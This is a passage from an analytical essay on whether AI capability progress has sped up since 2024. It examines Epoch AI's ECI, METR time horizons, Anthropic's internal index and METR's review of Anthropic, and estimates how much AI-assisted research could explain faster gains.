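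Two results limit how much the flat stretch can explain. Nguyen and Fithian also estimated each model's ability directly, without converting it to minutes. After rescaling, these abilities almost matched the logarithms of the horizons from a formula like METR's. That formula ignores the flat stretch because it assumes a straight line, and its results happen to follow ability better than true horizons would. Growth also remained fast after models left the flat stretch. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4.5, the horizon rose from 60 to 320 minutes, doubling about every 3.7 months, compared with about every seven months before 2024.

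The method still assumes that success falls equally steeply with difficulty for every task. If long tasks magnify small improvements in reliability, as Lewis argues, the ability estimates would also be distorted. The longest tasks in the reanalysis took about 30 hours, and Nguyen and Fithian warn that the relation between time and difficulty could change again on longer ones. That uncertainty applies more to METR's latest tasks than to its 2024 record.

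### What programming and mathematics leave out

The speed-up may be real but confined to the areas that developers train for most, and this is harder to rule out. *How to game the METR plot* points out that, when it was published, only 14 tasks fell in the length range that mattered most for the leading models. Most were security puzzles or machine-learning exercises, which test skills that OpenAI had publicly said it was targeting. Succeeding at one or two more of these tasks could lengthen a model's time horizon considerably.

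WeirdML also consists of programming tasks, so even within programming the speed-up may depend on how closely a test resembles what developers train for. This supports Epoch AI's own caution that progress may not have sped up on tasks whose answers are hard to check.

METR has found similar exponential trends in other fields, though with very different time horizons. This is evidence of rapid growth outside software, but it doesn't show whether that growth sped up in 2024. METR also found that models did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the whole result than when automatic tests scored it.

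For the November update, METR added tasks that require judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kinniment and colleagues found that models are improving on hard-to-score tasks as well. But these tasks are new, and without comparable scores from 2023 nobody can tell whether that improvement has sped up.

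### One number or four

If abilities improve at different speeds, a single index can speed up just because its mix of benchmarks changes. Suppose one ability gains 6 points a year and another gains 16. An index that weights them 80% and 20% gains 8 points a year, while one that weights them 10% and 90% gains 15. Switching from the first weights to the second would reproduce Epoch AI's rates from before and after April 2024, even though neither ability sped up. But that is a very large change in weights, so a moderate shift towards mathematics and programming could explain only part of the increase.

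In August 2026, researchers extended the Bayesian version of the ECI from one axis to four to try to separate the abilities. They named the axes after the benchmarks that defined them most clearly: fluid intelligence (abstract puzzles), scientific knowledge and reasoning, agentic capabilities (long tasks on a computer) and legacy question answering (older tests). The four-axis version predicted withheld scores much better than the single-axis version did. It also placed the best models above every human comparison group on science but below human experts on abstract puzzles, a difference that a single score cannot show.

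Progress at the frontier showed no sign of slowing on the first three axes, and on agentic capabilities it appeared to speed up with the latest releases. Progress on the fourth axis could not be measured because the tests that define it most clearly had no results from models released after mid-2024.

These results are too fragile to settle the question of pace. The researchers had scores for only 6% of the possible combinations, and the fit did not converge on one answer until they added assumptions. One assumption was that each new model in a family probably improves on the last, and by more when the gap between releases is longer. This pulls the scores towards steady progress, which the ECI's method does not do. Even with the added assumptions, four of the ten runs placed the human groups and some older models differently. The researchers also calculated their trends over the latest year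 and a half, which is too short a period to test the step-up of 2024.

### Task lengths in real use

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) criticizes what all these measures imply about ordinary work. Naam compared benchmark extrapolations with data from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI. For the same models, the 80% time horizons converted from ECI scores were 33 times as long as the horizon OpenAI observed internally and 41 times as long as Google's. The frontier score of September 1 converted to 26.7 hours, 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's. These ratios imply real-world horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

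Other evidence points to a large gap. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them, including the two with the highest ECI scores, met the standard the organisation expects of an employee.

METR would also expect a gap, since it says that horizons across all economically valuable tasks probably range over several orders of magnitude. A factor of 33 is about one and a half orders of magnitude. Part of the gap may arise because METR times newcomers, while companies may base their figures on staff who know the work and are much faster, as METR's engineers were on their own code.

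Impossible tasks could account for more of it. Naam lists them among the objections to the comparison. Some requests in real work lack the necessary information or have no solution, so even a perfect model would fail. If 15% of tasks are impossible, a model must succeed on 94% of the rest to reach 80% overall. For the model with an α of 6 and a β of 0.75, this would cut the 80% time horizon from 71 minutes to 20. If more than 20% of tasks were impossible, it would have no 80% horizon.

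None of this would change the measured pace if the gap stayed constant, because a real-world horizon one thirty-third as long as METR's would still double every 3.6 months. But Naam argues that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than the extrapolations predicted. If that continued, it would be strong evidence that benchmark gains no longer carry over to real-world work at the same rate.

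Four months is a short test, since METR's trend predicts only slightly more than one doubling in that time. The tasks may also have become harder, because people tend to give a model harder work as they trust it more, which lowers its success rate even as it improves. Naam's comparison uses little or no data from Anthropic, which has not published figures as detailed as OpenAI's.

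## Reading the newest results: has the pace risen again since late 2025?

In mid-August 2026, the best public ECI score was nearly two months behind the trend line for reasoning models. By mid-November, it was about five months ahead. Someone judging the pace from the latest score alone would have reported a slowdown in August and a speed-up in November. To interpret either gap, a reader needs to know how far record scores normally fall from the line.

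### How Epoch AI builds its prediction interval

Epoch AI's September 2026 analysis gives a 90% prediction interval for the score of the next record-setting model at each date. The interval accounts for uncertainty in the trend line, which comes from errors in the scores, and for the scatter of individual models around that line.

Epoch AI starts from its 500 bootstrap versions of the index, each with slightly different scores. In each version it fits a new line to the record-setters, with an intercept a, a slope b and a residual standard deviation s, the typical distance of the records from that line. It then surrounds each line with a Student-t distribution. This is a bell curve with thick tails, which allow for the fact that only about a dozen models determine s. For a date t,

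probability that the next record is below x = average over the 500 versions of F((x − a − bt) / s)

where F is the cumulative Student-t distribution. The interval runs from the score with a 5% probability to the score with a 95% probability.

On Epoch AI's central scores, the 13 reasoning records typically lie 1.2 points from the line. That scatter alone would give an interval of about 2.1 points either side of the line. The interval for November 9, 2026 is much wider, from 3.5 points below the line to 6.0 above. Most of the extra width comes from differences between the 500 versions, which stretch or shrink the scale most at scores far from its two anchors.

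The stretching makes a high score look less unusual than it is. In a version that stretches the top of the scale, the line is steeper, but a new top model would probably score higher too, so it would be fairer to measure the model's distance from the line within each version. The formula also leaves out the ordinary uncertainty of a line fitted to 13 points, which has a smaller effect and makes a high score look more unusual than it is. Including it would widen the scatter by November from 2.1 to 2.5 points either side.

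### From two months behind to five months ahead

The table compares each public record since December 2025 with Epoch AI's September line.

| Model | Date | ECI | Line | 90% interval | Distance from line |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Pro | Dec 11, 2025 | 155.1 | 155.0 | 152.3 to 158.9 | +0.1 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | Feb 5, 2026 | 156.2 | 157.1 | 154.4 to 161.3 | −0.9 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | Mar 5, 2026 | 158.6 | 158.2 | 155.4 to 162.6 | +0.3 |
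| GPT-5.5 Pro | Apr 23, 2026 | 161.7 | 160.1 | 157.2 to 164.8 | +1.6 |
| Claude Fable 5 | Jun 9, 2026 | 162.5 | 162.0 | 158.9 to 166.9 | +0.5 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Sep 1, 2026 | 164 | 165.2 | 161.9 to 170.7 | −1.2 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Sep 3, 2026 | 166, later 169 | 165.3 | 162.0 to 170.8 | +0.7, later +3.7 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Nov 9, 2026 | 174 | 167.9 | 164.4 to 173.9 | +6.1 |

The September dates are when the testing company Artificial Analysis published its Fable 5.1 results (2026) and *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026). The scores of 164 and 166 come from Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. Bogaart and colleagues reported the later figure of 169 and the score of 174 for Fable 5.2.

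On August 13, Fable 5's 162.48 was still the best score, while the line had reached 164.48. The line had passed 162.48 around June 23, so the frontier was 51 days behind. This was fairly normal, because the best score stays flat between records while the line keeps rising. The 13 records came 53 days apart on average, and the line rises 2 points in that time, so a frontier that was keeping pace would often be 2 points behind just before the next record. The interval applies to new records, not to the best score on an arbitrary day.

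Fable 5.2 departs more seriously from the line. Its score of 174 is 6.1 points above it, a level the line will not reach until mid-April 2027. Bogaart and colleagues rounded the score to a whole number, so the exact value could be just inside or just outside the upper edge of the interval. But the gap is more than five times the typical scatter of earlier records, so ordinary variation between models is a poor explanation. Either the frontier really moved ahead of the line or the scale changed after September.

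OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra followed about a week later. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) covered it on November 17, and Hong named it and Fable 5.2 the same day as the top two models on the ECI. It must therefore have scored at least about as high as GPT-6 Astra, whose 169 is nearly a point above the line. It adds a point to the frontier fit only if it beat Fable 5.2.

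### Comparing November scores with a September line

The November scores and the September line come from different versions of the index. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* dates the Bayesian update to November 4, five days before Anthropic released Fable 5.2. If the update raised Fable 5.2's score by a point, about the average shift, subtracting that point would reduce the model's lead over the line from a little over five months to a little over four.

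Some top scores have moved further. GPT-6 Astra rose from 166 in Lee's analysis to 169 in November, perhaps because of new benchmark results, the new method or both. If every top score had risen by 3 points, Fable 5.2 would be at 171 on the September scale, two and a half months ahead of the line and well inside the interval. Earlier revisions to top scores were also upward. In June, the news site ProPakistani reported scores of 161 for Fable 5 and 160 for GPT-5.5 Pro, and by September Epoch AI had them at 162.5 and 161.7.

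Nearly perfect benchmark scores add to the uncertainty. OpenAI reports in its launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, that the model scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a test of learning unfamiliar interactive games. Tim H's objection to how Epoch AI enters perfect scores affects results like these the most.

Comparing two scores from the same version avoids part of this problem. In November, Fable 5.2 was 5 points ahead of GPT-6 Astra, which had come out 67 days earlier. The September line rises only 2.6 points in that time. The 5-point gain is equivalent to 27 points a year, or between 22 and 33 allowing for rounding. That is about twice the average of 14 points a year for the 12 earlier steps between reasoning records, but half of those steps were also faster than 22 points a year. The fast steps alternated with slow ones.

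So the change of method probably does not explain the whole gap, but it could explain up to half. The best check would be to refit the line to the new scores of all the record-setters and measure Fable 5.2 against the new line.

### Why the end of a series misleads

With so few records, the choice of starting point can determine the result. From GPT-5 in August 2025 to Fable 5 in June 2026, the frontier rose by 14.9 points a year. Measured from GPT-5 Pro, two months later, it rose by 18.2 points a year. GPT-5 Pro was 2.1 points below the line, further below than any other reasoning record. Someone who looks at the graph and measures from where the climb seems to begin is likely to choose a low point like that.

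Shorter windows give less reliable estimates of the pace. The best score rose at 2.5 points a year between April 23 and August 13, 2026, but at 27 points a year between June 9 and November 9. A line fitted to the five records from December 2025 to June 2026 rises by 16.7 points a year, with a standard error of 2.3, so that fit alone is not a good reason to reject the old pace of 14.

The last point in a series also has an unusually strong influence on a fitted slope because it sits at the end of the line. Adding Fable 5.2 to the 13 earlier records raises the slope from 14.2 to 15.6 points a year. A 10% increase from a single model is large for a trend that covers more than two years, but it is far from a doubling.

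Large releases can bring several months of gains to the public at once. OpenAI charged two and a half times as much per token for GPT-6 Astra as for GPT-5.6 Sol, which may mean GPT-6 Astra was a much larger model. If so, part of its gain came from an increase in size that OpenAI could not keep repeating at the same rate. GPT-6.2 Astra was 20% cheaper than GPT-6 Astra and scored 5 points higher on Artificial Analysis' own index, so its improvement is less likely to have come from size. Prices are only a rough guide to size, since they also depend on competition and running costs.

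A single release can also look very different on another index. On the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index in September, GPT-6 Astra only matched GPT-5.6 Sol and was 5 points behind Fable 5.1. Lee gives a partial explanation. GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 when Epoch AI scored it on mathematics benchmarks alone, but on software engineering alone it scored 164, behind Fable 5.1's 167. An index with less mathematics would have shown a smaller advance or none.

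Luck tends to inflate record scores, and the bias grows when several models are close together. If four models are equally capable and each score has an independent error with a standard deviation of 1 point, the highest score will be about 1 point too high on average. This is close to the situation in the summer of 2026, when Fable 5, GPT-5.5 Pro, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored within 1.5 points of one another.

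Finally, people check the same curve after every release. A record has a 5% chance of landing above the interval even if the pace hasn't changed. With about seven records a year, the chance that at least one does so is 30%, assuming independent errors. But the errors are partly shared, because all the records depend on the same estimated line. This makes a false alarm somewhat less likely in any one year, but false alarms also tend to come in runs. Two high scores in a row are therefore weaker evidence than two independent surprises.

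### Todd's case and what happened to it

The public argument about a second acceleration started months before Fable 5.2. In the spring of 2026, after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, Todd reviewed benchmarks, company revenue, researchers' productivity and the price of computing power, and concluded that Anthropic might be starting an acceleration but that it was too early to tell.

The benchmark evidence seemed to conflict. Outside estimates put Mythos at about 161 on the ECI, roughly on trend, while Anthropic's own index showed about six months of progress in two months. Todd guessed that Anthropic's index contained more programming and agentic tasks than the ECI. A reader pointed out that the outside estimates were converted from Anthropic's figures, so the two results were not independent. Todd noted that 161 was probably slightly too high because Anthropic had made an error in scaling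 its index.

Revenue growth had sped up more clearly. The combined revenue of the leading companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. But OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold. As Anthropic's share of the total increased, the total's growth rate would rise even if neither company's did. Todd expected growth to slow if Anthropic could no longer take customers from OpenAI.

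Todd doubted that AI's help with research could explain Mythos. In an Anthropic survey, staff estimated that Mythos made them four times as productive. Todd thought this far too high, partly because METR had found that software engineers greatly overestimate how much AI speeds them up. Greenblatt estimated 1.6 times. Because research also needs computing power, Todd calculated that a 1.6-fold gain would raise the pace of progress by only about 20%. Anthropic estimated that even a true fourfold gain would less than double the pace.

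The rental price of AI chips had risen 30% in four months, after years of falling by about 30% a year. Prices would rise like this if AI work were becoming more valuable faster than companies could add chips, but popular new coding products could also have caused a brief increase.

Todd therefore thought the more likely explanation was luck, catching up or one unusually large training run. He listed five things to watch over the next three months: Mythos's time horizon at 80% reliability, whether the next one or two big releases were above trend on the ECI, Anthropic's revenue growth, better estimates of AI's effect on productivity, and chip prices.

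The result of the ECI test would have depended on when it was applied. GPT-5.5 Pro scored 2.3 points above a line fitted only to records up to March 2026, and Fable 5 scored 1.4 points above it. By June, the test would therefore have indicated that the pace had risen again, although 2.3 points is about the limit of normal scatter. The case weakened in July, when GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 did not beat Fable 5 and fell about 2 points below the September line, but Fable 5.2 strengthened it again in November.

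A single unrepeatable training run has become a less convincing explanation for recent progress, because large gains have kept coming from more than one developer. Spending on computing power is also rising, fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI, according to Epoch AI. These totals include the cost of serving customers, so they do not show how much went into training. But they do suggest that a developer could follow one big increase in spending with another. If so, AI-driven research would not be needed to explain faster progress.

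### How long it would take to tell a jump from a new slope

If Fable 5.2 was a one-off jump, later records should rise from 174 at the old pace and reach 180 by mid-April 2027. If the pace has doubled, they should rise by about 28 points a year and reach 186 by then. The old trend line, without a jump, reaches 174 on that date.

The next record is unlikely to show whether scores jumped or the pace doubled. If it arrives after the usual 53 days, around New Year, its expected score is 176 after a jump and 178 at a doubled pace. Two models can easily differ by that much through scatter alone. The table shows how many records after Fable 5.2 are needed for a 90% chance of detecting a faster slope, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. It assumes that records keep arriving every 53 days, with the same scatter as before and no further revisions to the index.

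| New pace relative to 14 points a year | Further records | Time after November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 3 | 5 months |
| 1.5 times | 5 | 9 months |
| 1.3 times | 7 | 12 months |
| 1.2 times | 11 | 19 months |

A doubling should therefore be visible by about April 2027. The 20% increase that Todd calculated from researchers' productivity would not be visible until the middle of 2028, and something else would probably have changed the trend by then. These dates are optimistic, because if Fable 5.2's score is too high by luck, a line that starts from it will be too shallow and hide a real speed-up.

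A long wait for the next record would suggest that Fable 5.2 was an outlier and that other models are still following the old line. In that case, few of them should beat 174 before the spring of 2027.

Time horizons provide a partial check in the meantime. Kinniment and colleagues report that time horizons for public models double every 3.6 months, which corresponds to about 17 ECI points a year under the rule of 5 points per doubling. This is closer to the old pace than to twice that pace, but the rule is too rough to exclude a moderate increase.

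### The case for one line since 2024

Some readers of the same data see no second change in the frontier's slope. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a forum thread that was still active in November 2026, nostalgebraist (2024) argues that the slope roughly doubled in mid-to-late 2024 and has been about constant since. A second doubling would have made the frontier four times as steep as the original trend, which nostalgebraist does not see in the ECI.

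The records up to June 2026 support this view. From GPT-5.2 Pro to Fable 5, the frontier rose by 15 points a year, almost exactly the pace since 2024. Four times the non-reasoning models' pace would have been about 26 points a year. Extending the period to Fable 5.2 raises the pace to 21, between those two rates, but the whole increase comes from the models released since September.

A single line can still fit the reasoning records with GPT-6 Astra (169) and Fable 5.2 (174) included, though less well than before. The best such line rises by 15.9 points a year. Its typical error is 1.8 points, up from 1.2, and Fable 5.2 is still 3.7 points above it. But two points at the end of the series, scored with a different method from the rest, are not enough to reject a single line. Bogaart and colleagues are similarly cautious, calling Fable 5.2's score notable but "just one data point" in the debate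 about whether AI is speeding up its own development.

Nostalgebraist accepts that Anthropic's public models began improving faster in late 2025. On this account, OpenAI's models had a similar speed-up a year earlier, and the frontier has followed whichever company was ahead. The frontier's slope could stay nearly constant while Anthropic accelerated because Anthropic was still catching up for much of that time.

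## One developer's curve and the industry's curve

Anthropic's public models gained about 14 ECI points a year until November 2025 and have gained at least 23 a year since, while OpenAI's pace has changed much less. Most of the evidence for a second acceleration therefore comes from one company. Researchers disagree about the cause and have proposed reasoning training, a larger class of model, more computing power, and the use of AI in AI research.

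### How the frontier hides individual developers

A developer that speeds up while it is behind does not move the frontier until it takes the lead. The frontier then gets steeper, even though no developer changed pace on that date. In the invented example below, each developer doubles its pace once, A after year 1 and B after year 3.

| | Year 0 | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
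| Developer A | 100 | 105 | 115 | 125 | 135 | 145 |
| Developer B | 98 | 106 | 114 | 122 | 138 | 154 |
| Frontier | 100 | 106 | 115 | 125 | 138 | 154 |

The frontier gains 6, 9, 10, 13 and 16 points in successive years. Someone who saw only the bottom row would conclude that progress was speeding up every year, to more than two and a half times its original pace.

An analyst draws one developer's curve by keeping only the models that beat all of that developer's earlier ones, then fitting the same kinds of line used for the industry. This leaves few points per developer, so a single unusual model affects the fit more. The next table uses the simplest measure, the average pace between milestone models, calculated from scores in Epoch AI's September 2026 data.

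| Developer | From | To | Points a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4 (March 2023), 126.2 | o1-mini (September 2024), 136.6 | 6.9 |
| OpenAI | o1-mini, 136.6 | GPT-5 (August 2025), 150.0 | 14.9 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5, 150.0 | GPT-5.5 Pro (April 2026), 161.7 | 16.5 |
| Anthropic | Claude 2 (July 2023), 119.5 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024), 130.0 | 11.1 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 130.0 | Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025), just under 150 | about 14 |
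| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.5, just under 150 | Claude Fable 5 (June 2026), 162.5 | about 23 |

OpenAI's pace doubled in 2024 and has risen only slightly since. Anthropic's pace rose a little in 2024, then by a factor of about 1.7 in late 2025. The later scores from November 2026 don't change this pattern. With Fable 5.2 at 174, Anthropic's pace since Opus 4.5 is 25 points a year. With GPT-6 Astra at 169, OpenAI's pace since GPT-5 is just under 18 points a year, or 15 using Astra's original score of 166.

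OpenAI's first figure is the least reliable. GPT-4's large lead over its competitors makes the following year and a half look slow, and o1-mini's sudden jump has the opposite effect.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

Public scores leave out models that developers have trained but not released. Anthropic's internal index, the AECI, includes them and adds the company's own benchmarks. Both indices put Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130, but they diverge at higher scores. According to oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news summary, OpenAI's o3 has an AECI of 149, compared with 147 on the public index. Lifland (2026), in *Seth Lifland's Shortform*, gives Fable 5.2 an AECI of 179.4, more than 5 points above its public score. Both models are 11 or 12% further from Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the AECI. If the AECI increased every model's distance by the same percentage, the ratio between two slopes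 would be the same on both indices. However, OpenAI's o1 doesn't fit this pattern, because its two scores are almost the same.

METR's assessment relies on the AECI for its main public measurement. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR assigned the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff to the review, which ran from August 12 until October 29. METR interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. Lorica notes that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or its unreleased models.

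METR estimates that Anthropic's AECI scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did from March 2024 until then, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. According to dprkay, the later line on METR's graph rises by about 29 points a year, which implies an earlier pace of about 15.

Other reasonable analyses of the same scores gave ratios between 1.1 and 2.9. That range is more worrying than the interval, because a ratio of 1.1 would mean almost no acceleration. METR also lists reasons the true figure could be lower, including an unusually slow earlier period, and warns that Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated.

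Anthropic had published an estimate of about 1.7 with its latest Haiku model, and Mowshowitz says the estimate rose to 1.9 because METR added unreleased internal models. The public ECI also gives about 1.7 up to June 2026, so the case for some acceleration at Anthropic doesn't depend on unreleased models. According to Mowshowitz, METR's staff had not expected a large acceleration before they began. Greenblatt had forecast a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

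Scores published since the assessment have continued at roughly the new pace. Lifland reports that Anthropic disclosed an internal model with an AECI of 186.3 in early December. A commenter in the same thread calculates that Anthropic's best internal score rose by 4.5 points between September and November, a rate of 27 points a year. The commenter adds that Anthropic may have changed the index's weights, since Claude Mythos 5.2's launch document gave a score 2.3 points lower than the one Anthropic later used for Fable 5.2. That difference is about half of the two-month gain.

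Readers have to take much of METR's wider conclusion on trust because Anthropic could remove any non-public information. METR reports that Anthropic removed more than half of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other developers speed up. According to Bot Mutiny, the missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress, key intermediate measures and details of possible bottlenecks. METR did publish a table describing what it could not discuss. It also said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so releasing everything might not settle the argument.

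METR took no payment for the work, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. One team member received a job offer from Anthropic during talks with the company and declined it. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. METR also acknowledged that it could lose future access to companies by criticising redactions.

### Why the estimate falls to 1.4

When METR included models from all developers, the ratio fell from 1.9 to 1.4. METR said the difference may exist because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other developers do.

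The public ECI shows a similar gap. Anthropic had the highest-scoring model in March 2024, with Claude 3 Opus, and again in November 2026, with Fable 5.2. Anthropic's curve and the industry's curve therefore start and end at the same models and differ only in between.

| | March 2024 | November 2025 | November 2026 | Pace before | Pace after | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's best public model | 126.5 | 150 | 174 | 13.5 | 25 | 1.9 |
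| Best public model from any developer | 126.5 | 153 | 174 | 15.4 | 21.5 | 1.4 |

In November 2025 Anthropic was 3 points behind the frontier, set by Google's Gemini 3 Pro. That deficit accounts for the whole difference between Anthropic's ratio of 1.9 and the industry's 1.4. If the index scored Opus 4.5 about 3 points too low, Anthropic's true ratio would also be 1.4, as in METR's first reading. If Gemini 3 Pro's score was 3 points too high because Google had tuned it to benchmarks, both ratios would be about 1.9, as in METR's second reading.

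A third possibility is that the scores are accurate and Anthropic was behind, then caught up. In that case, its pace rose by a factor of 1.9 while the industry's rose by a factor of 1.4. The close match with METR's figures is partly luck, since METR used a different index and fitted lines through many models. The score of 174 also comes from a later version of the ECI than the other scores. But the calculation shows that both ratios can be right, and that the lower one is the better starting point for forecasting the industry.

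### The same gain, a year later

nostalgebraist goes further and doubts that the late-2025 change at Anthropic was a new kind of event. On this reading, OpenAI's doubling of pace in 2024 and Anthropic's a year later both came from large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning. Nobody credited coding agents with the earlier doubling, since the agents of 2024 were not good enough to help much. Nostalgebraist therefore asks why an almost identical doubling at a second company should need a different explanation.

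The slopes in the earlier table fit this account well. Each developer had one large change of pace, and the two changes were about a year apart and roughly similar in size. OpenAI's models have kept improving by about 15 points a year or more since September 2024, which answers the objection that a gain from reasoning training should have worn off by now. A similar gain at Anthropic could easily have lasted through the year that METR measured.

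Anthropic's release of its first reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in February 2025 is awkward for this reading. According to figures from oaoage, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, its October 2024 update and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same pretraining loss, but AECI scores of 130, 133 and 140. The last step added 7 points in four months, almost none of them from pretraining. Yet Anthropic's public scores then rose by only about 11 points a year from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Opus 4.5.

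Reasoning made Anthropic's scores jump in early 2025, but their slope did not get steeper, whereas OpenAI's scores jumped and started rising faster at about the same time. Nostalgebraist's reading could still be right if Anthropic did not greatly increase its reinforcement learning until the second half of 2025. That is plausible, but the public scores are not enough to confirm it.

METR's view of the causes is closer to this than the headlines suggested. It thinks non-AI factors probably influenced the start of the acceleration in late 2025. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic held a similar position in August. The company was fairly confident that its 2025 speed-up came from factors other than AI, but believed its models had been a key factor in keeping the faster trends going. The disagreement is therefore mainly about 2026, and about whether the gain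 from reasoning training would have faded without help from AI.

Pretraining loss could help separate these explanations, because reinforcement learning comes after pretraining and so does not affect the loss. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) published Anthropic's loss curve for the first time. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) found a sharp speed-up in OpenAI's loss data since early 2026. A late arrival of reasoning training would not explain that speed-up.

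### A larger class of model

Anthropic sells models in size classes, and Opus was the largest until Mythos arrived in 2026. Adding a bigger class might raise scores once without changing the pace afterwards. In Anthropic's own figures from that spring, a line through its earlier record scores rose by 13.6 AECI points a year. Claude Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above that line, but Claude Opus 4.7, a later release from the smaller class, was only 1 point above it.

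The difference of 4.8 points equals about four months of progress at the earlier rate of 15 points a year. If it was a one-off gain, subtracting it from the 29 points on METR's later line leaves 24 points for the year, about 1.6 times the earlier rate.

Dprkay's redrawn graph, which treats Opus and Mythos as separate families, gives nearly the same answer, with the slope after the jump 1.63 times the slope before it. Dprkay then moved the change of slope to ten weeks after an early version of Mythos Preview, to allow time for researchers to start using the model and for the benefits to reach the next one. This raised the ratio to 1.69. Both figures are well within METR's interval and still show a considerable acceleration.

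The Opus results are more mixed. Opus 5, released in July 2026, scored within a point of Fable 5 on the public index. That put the Opus family's gains since Opus 4.5 at 17 to 21 points a year, a modest increase from 14. But Opus 5.5 followed in September with a gain of about 7 AECI points. When dprkay excluded Mythos, the recent Opus trend rose by 34.8 points a year, faster than the Mythos line's 27 to 29.

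Those two trends cannot both continue for long. At these rates, a 5-point gap between the families would close in under a year, and Opus models would then be better than the larger Mythos models. Dprkay suspects that Opus is catching up because Anthropic can now train it on the output of Mythos, a technique called distillation. If so, the latest Opus slope would be temporary. Dprkay acknowledges that distillation would not fully explain why Opus 5.5 came so close to the Mythos line.

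METR, which had Anthropic's compute figures for each kind of training, is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Anthropic's computing power has been growing quickly for years, so it contributed to progress both before and after October 2025. That growth could explain a steeper slope only if it had sped up, and METR concluded that it had not.

That finding does not fully rule out a jump caused by model size. Dprkay at first took it to mean that Mythos had used no more compute than the trend predicted, then noticed that it might apply only to the slope. If Mythos was on the compute trend, either Opus 4.7 and 4.8 must have been well below it, or better algorithms must somehow have helped Mythos much more than Opus. If the Opus models were unusually small, the gap between the families would also look like a leap by Mythos.

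Dprkay thinks Anthropic's pace has probably doubled by now, but was closer to 1.5 times the old rate for much of 2026. Because the error bars are very large, dprkay also lists noise as a possible explanation.

### How much of the acceleration AI could have caused

METR guesses that AI is responsible for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%, but calls this judgement substantially uncertain. Anthropic's pace rose from 1 to 1.9 times the old rate. If AI caused 80% of that increase, or 0.72, it would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old rate by itself.

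Cotra has worked out how much AI would have to help researchers to double the rate of progress. Cotra divides progress into two sources, more training compute and better algorithms. Suppose that each used to add 1 unit a year. If compute still adds 1 unit, algorithms must add 3 to double the total to 4, so algorithmic progress must triple. If algorithms had originally contributed twice as much as compute, they would need to speed up 2.5 times. Cotra uses a range of two to three times.

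Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas, so faster work alone does not speed up algorithms in proportion. Cotra assumes that

algorithmic progress = √(research labour × computing power for experiments)

With computing power unchanged, doubling algorithmic progress takes four times the labour, and tripling it takes nine times. Faster progress also uses up the easiest ideas sooner, so the labour required grows over time. Cotra's final estimate is roughly ten times the labour, as though each researcher had ten days to work for every calendar day.

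Anthropic staff have informally reported a gain of about 12 times, which Cotra finds surprisingly close to the tenfold figure. But people judge such gains poorly, as METR's earlier work with software engineers showed. The calculation behind the tenfold figure assumes that AI caused the doubling, so the figure is not independent evidence that it did. With METR's figure of 80% and equal contributions from compute and algorithms, the same formulas give a labour gain of about six times, before allowing for ideas getting harder to find.

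Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, used code output to estimate the minimum by which coding agents raise a researcher's effective output. Kwa started from Anthropic's report that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Coding is only part of research, so Kwa tried several economic models of how the parts combine. In all of them, coding agents more than doubled a researcher's effective output, provided that the new code was as good and as concise as the old. Others at METR disagree with Kwa's assumptions and conclusion. In Cotra's equal-shares version, doubling researchers' effective output, which is Kwa's minimum, would raise the overall pace by only about 20%, far too little to account for what METR measured.

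Some Anthropic researchers named causes other than AI. Of the 11 quoted in METR's assessment, dprkay counts two who pointed to hiring, one ranking it first among the causes and the other placing it in the top two. Another preferred a non-AI explanation that Anthropic redacted. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help, although researchers described "signs of life".

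Grendel1209 (2026) argues in *Grendel1209's Shortform* that OpenAI's published data count against METR's conclusion. OpenAI's researchers increased their use of AI by about 900% from July to November 2026, and their code output also rose steeply, but the number of experiments per researcher almost levelled off. Because these researchers also have strong models, Grendel1209 would expect a clear effect at OpenAI if AI help were enough to double the pace at Anthropic.

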